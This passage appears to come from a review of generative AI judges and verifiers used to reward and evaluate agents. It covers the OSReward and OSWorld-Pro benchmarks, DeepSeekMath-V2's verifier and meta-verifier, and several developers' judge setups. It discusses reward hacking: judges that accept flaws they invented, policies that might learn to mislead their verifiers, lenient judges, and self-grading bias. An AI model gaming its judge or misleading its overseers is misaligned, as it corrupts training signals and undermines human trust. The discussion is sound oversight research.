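The 9B judge costs $1.36 for the full set, or about $68 for the training run above. The 35B version was slightly less accurate on the full set but 2.4 points better on the hard set by balanced accuracy. It uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, so this comparison is a poor test of what size adds.

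Much of the 9B judge's 21-point gain on hard recordings came from rejecting more runs, on a set where most runs had failed. Its balanced accuracy rose by only six points and is still below that of Gemini 3 Flash, which scores 65.2% and costs $2.02. But the 9B judge catches more of the hard failures than Gemini 3 Flash does, so a developer who worries most about rewarding failed runs might still prefer it.

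Keeping only the recordings on which judges agreed removes cases where one judge made a mistake, but it leaves the mistakes that judges share, which Sun and colleagues found to be common. The training labels therefore probably include some acceptances that were unanimous but wrong.

The trained judges kept some of their strictness on three older computer-use benchmarks, where they caught more failures than general Qwen models did. Judges in general are still less accurate on long runs. On OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, the accuracy of eight judges fell from 76% to 57% once a run passed 16 steps. These figures measure agreement with programs that check the outcome, and those programs also make errors.

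### Size and effort within one model family

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set judges a more detailed task in *OSWorld-Pro*. They divided 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals to be completed in order, such as opening a presentation and then adding a slide at the end. For every step of a recording, people marked which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether it was feasible, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. The judge has to reproduce all these labels in one pass, and the recordings average 55 steps.

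That means sending up to hundreds of screenshots in one request, which only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted. Using one family makes the results narrower but the comparison cleaner. The three models, Luna, Terra and Sol, each ran at six levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, so Wang and colleagues infer their size order from their prices.

In the table, "Step score" is the average macro-F1 over the four labels. Macro-F1 averages separate scores for "yes" and "no", so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common label. "Subgoals" is the share of subgoals whose final status the judge got right. "Cost" is the cost of judging all 305 tasks once.

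| Judge and effort | Step score | Subgoals | Feasibility only | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, none | 71.0 | 84.3% | 58.9 | $9.53 |
| Luna, maximum | 75.7 | 91.2% | 58.9 | $15.45 |
| Terra, none | 77.2 | 91.5% | 65.2 | $95.36 |
| Terra, low | 75.6 | 89.1% | 66.0 | $97.74 |
| Terra, maximum | 80.9 | 93.9% | 62.0 | $155.04 |
| Sol, none | 74.8 | 83.8% | 67.5 | $188.99 |
| Sol, medium | 80.1 | 92.9% | 64.1 | $198.52 |
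| Sol, maximum | 82.0 | 94.1% | 61.9 | $249.60 |
| Second human labeller | 95.4 | 95.6% | 91.6 | – |

At maximum effort, moving from Luna to Terra adds 5.2 points to the step score for ten times the price, while moving from Terra to Sol adds only 1.1 points for 1.6 times the price. Whether the gains level off depends on the label. For completion, all three models score between 93 and 95. For progress, scores still rise with size, from 52.8 to 69.2 to 74.7, but remain far below the second labeller's 94.1. A larger judge still seems to help in deciding whether a step was useful.

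Using a smaller model with more reasoning effort was sometimes better value. Terra at maximum effort scored slightly higher than Sol at medium effort and cost 22% less. Luna at maximum effort matched Terra at low effort for about a sixth of the price. But Terra with no reasoning did about as well as it did at high effort, and better than at low or medium effort, which cost more. Wang and colleagues suggest that too small a reasoning budget cuts the reasoning short.

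Raising the reasoning effort adds relatively little to the cost here because the judge reads far more than it writes. Each task has about 145,000 tokens of input, while Sol writes about 2,000 tokens without reasoning and 12,000 at maximum effort. Maximum effort produces nearly six times as much output but raises the total cost by only 32%. With short inputs, the same increase in effort would raise the cost by a much larger percentage.

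Feasibility is the label that the models judge less well with more reasoning. Sol's score falls from 67.5 without reasoning to 61.9 at maximum effort, and Terra's also tends to fall. People marked 15.3% of the labels as infeasible, while Sol marked 9.7% without reasoning and only 5.1% at maximum effort. Sol was therefore more lenient than people about what the agent could have done, and more reasoning widened the gap. The judges in *OSReward* were also too lenient, but about what the agent had actually done. Feasibility is harder for people to judge too, because an option that seems to be missing may be in an unopened menu. Their agreement was still high, with a kappa of 0.85.

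Most of these results come from a single run. In early tests, the step score varied by at most 0.6 points across three repeated runs, so the one-point gap between Terra and Sol could be partly noise. The gap between no effort and maximum effort is too large for noise to explain.

### How the two benchmarks fit together

The results of *OSWorld-Pro* and *OSReward* seem to conflict, but they are compatible if reasoning helps a frontier judge up to some level and adds little beyond it. In *OSWorld-Pro*, reasoning clearly helped Sol, which got 94.1% of subgoals right with maximum effort instead of 83.8%. That removed almost two thirds of its errors, but nearly all of the gain came by medium effort. Going from extra high to maximum effort added 0.2 points on subgoals and nothing to the step score, which is close to what Sun and colleagues found for Claude at the same two settings.

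The tasks also differ. The judge gives one verdict on a whole run in *OSReward*, but in *OSWorld-Pro* it has to track many subgoals across dozens of steps, so written reasoning can help more. The explicit list of subgoals may also make the judge look for evidence of each one and give less weight to a general claim of success. Sun and colleagues suggest that telling judges to verify completion might reduce their leniency, but they didn't test this. The 94% and the 70% shouldn't be compared directly, because the first covers ordinary subgoals and the second covers recordings chosen for their difficulty.

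Wang and colleagues then used Sol at maximum effort to grade 14 agents, counting a task as a success only if the agent completed every feasible subgoal. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 77.7%. A judge that is right on 94.1% of subgoals could still be wrong about many whole tasks. If its errors were independent, with nine subgoals per task, it would misjudge at least one subgoal in 42% of tasks. Real errors probably cluster, so the true figure should be lower, but small differences between the leading agents still mean little. Wang and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that Sol ranked itself below four other models, but an impartial judge might have ranked it lower still, so bias remains possible.

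Both benchmarks give good evidence of how well strong judges assess existing recordings, but neither tests the same judge on increasingly capable agents or on an agent trained against that judge.

### A verifier that trains alongside its policy

In November 2025, DeepSeek described a judge built to keep pace with the model being trained. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs, with rewards from a reasoning judge. A program can check a final number but not a proof in ordinary language, so the judge has to find the errors itself.

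The first version of the judge, which they call a verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it finds, and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor gaps and 0 for a fatal error. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs in the same way, for problems drawn from a pool of 17,503 from contests. The verifier then trained with GRPO on the reward

1 − |its score − the expert's score|

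provided that its output had the right format.

Under that reward, a verifier that correctly scores a proof 0 earns full marks even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore also used expert labels to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws an analysis describes are real and justify the score. The verifier's new reward multiplies the old one by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented reason earns little.

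With this change, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier supplied both the ratings and part of the reward, so some of the rise could come from analyses that it rates higher but that are no better. Lai and colleagues' work on right verdicts with wrong reasons had the same aim, and reported better policies when the reward also covered reasons.

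The proof-writing policy then trained on the verifier's scores. It also had to assess its own proof, with the reward

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

For a worthless proof, the policy receives a reward of 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless and correctly explains the flaw, and zero if it rates the proof as perfect. Before this training, the policy tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find errors in them.

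As the policy improves, its remaining errors become harder to spot, and the verifier needs new examples of them. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in three steps:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a new proof.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes m checks, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw holds up, it gets a 1. Any other proof is discarded or sent to an expert.

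This uses repeated judging differently from a majority vote. Suppose the verifier detects a certain flaw in only 20% of its analyses. A majority vote over 16 analyses would almost always pass the proof, but there is a 97% chance that at least one analysis detects the flaw. If k is 1 and the meta-verifier confirms the flaw, the proof gets the right label. More sampling can therefore help on items where the judge is usually wrong, whereas it makes a majority vote less accurate on them.

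The method has two weak points. Running more analyses produces more false alarms, so the method depends on the meta-verifier to reject them. And if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, every analysis passes the proof, the label is 1, and the verifier trains on its own error. The second risk may grow over time, because each new policy starts from the verifier's parameters and each later verifier starts from a model that combines both roles, so the policy and verifier are likely to miss the same flaws.

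The automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say quality checks found good agreement with experts, but they give no figure.

For the hardest problems, the finished model began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses per problem. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results.

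| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, one more in part | 73.8% |
| Putnam Competition 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, and the best human contestant scored 90. Every problem the model fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the others, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

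Because experts graded the proofs, this is stronger evidence than most of the policy-training studies provide. If the policy had mainly learned to mislead its verifier, the experts would have found errors in proofs that the verifier had passed. So on these problems, the verifier was still useful to a much stronger policy at the end of training. This doesn't show that the extra verification was the reason, because Shao and colleagues report no comparison with a policy trained on the first verifier throughout, and their contest results combine more judging with far more proof writing. Their only curve of test-time effort shows proofs improving over up to seven rounds of revision, as scored by their own verifier.

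Proofs also suit this method because a flaw is either there or not, and confirming one is usually easier than finding it. The method might work less well for stories or advice, where a meta-verifier would have no comparable way to confirm a reported flaw.

### What other developers disclose

Since then, several developers have described using generative judges in their own training, mostly in a few paragraphs of a longer report. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a reasoning judge that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and outputs its confidence that the new answer is better. As in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a second model checks the judge's reasoning during training and lowers the judge's reward when it reaches the right preference through faulty logic. In a test of 200 training steps, the judge with this check did 0.5 to 3% better on every benchmark than the same judge without it. *Yuan3.0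 Flash* (2026) also uses generative judges for open-ended tasks, and uses rules for tasks with a definite answer.

Of these accounts, only Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) includes a scaling curve for a judge. The judge is a Qwen3 reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, trained with GRPO to compare two answers. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal test rose steadily during training. The curve shows the benefit of more training for one judge on fixed answers. It doesn't show the effects of the judge's size, reasoning or number of votes, or how well the policies trained with the judge performed. Raychev and colleagues' small judge also became steadily more accurate during training, yet its last version trained a worse policy than an earlier version did.

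Nvidia's later reports use compute for judging in different ways. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) again uses a 235-billion-parameter judge, which compares every pair of answers to a prompt. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) instead penalises the judge for long reasoning, which makes training substantially faster, and compares each answer only with one from Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. With 16 answers per prompt, that takes 16 comparisons instead of 120.

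A fixed opponent may become less useful as the policy improves. Once the policy beats it nearly every time, a simple win or loss no longer separates a good answer from a very good one. The Nemotron developers average scores on several criteria, which should delay this problem. They report how they trained the judge but not how much the shorter reasoning reduced its accuracy.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the closest link between judge and policy, since one model is both. For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with the policy itself, which grades answers against written rubrics. The model is trained to answer and grade at the same time, so any gain in its reasoning can also improve its judging. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust and says the method needs few human labels.

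This arrangement ensures that the judge is never an older or smaller model than the policy, but the judge may still miss the policy's mistakes, since a model that makes a false claim in an answer will probably accept the same claim when it grades one. DeepSeek's account of the method includes no measurements of the judge's accuracy as the policy improved, and no comparison with a separate judge or human graders.
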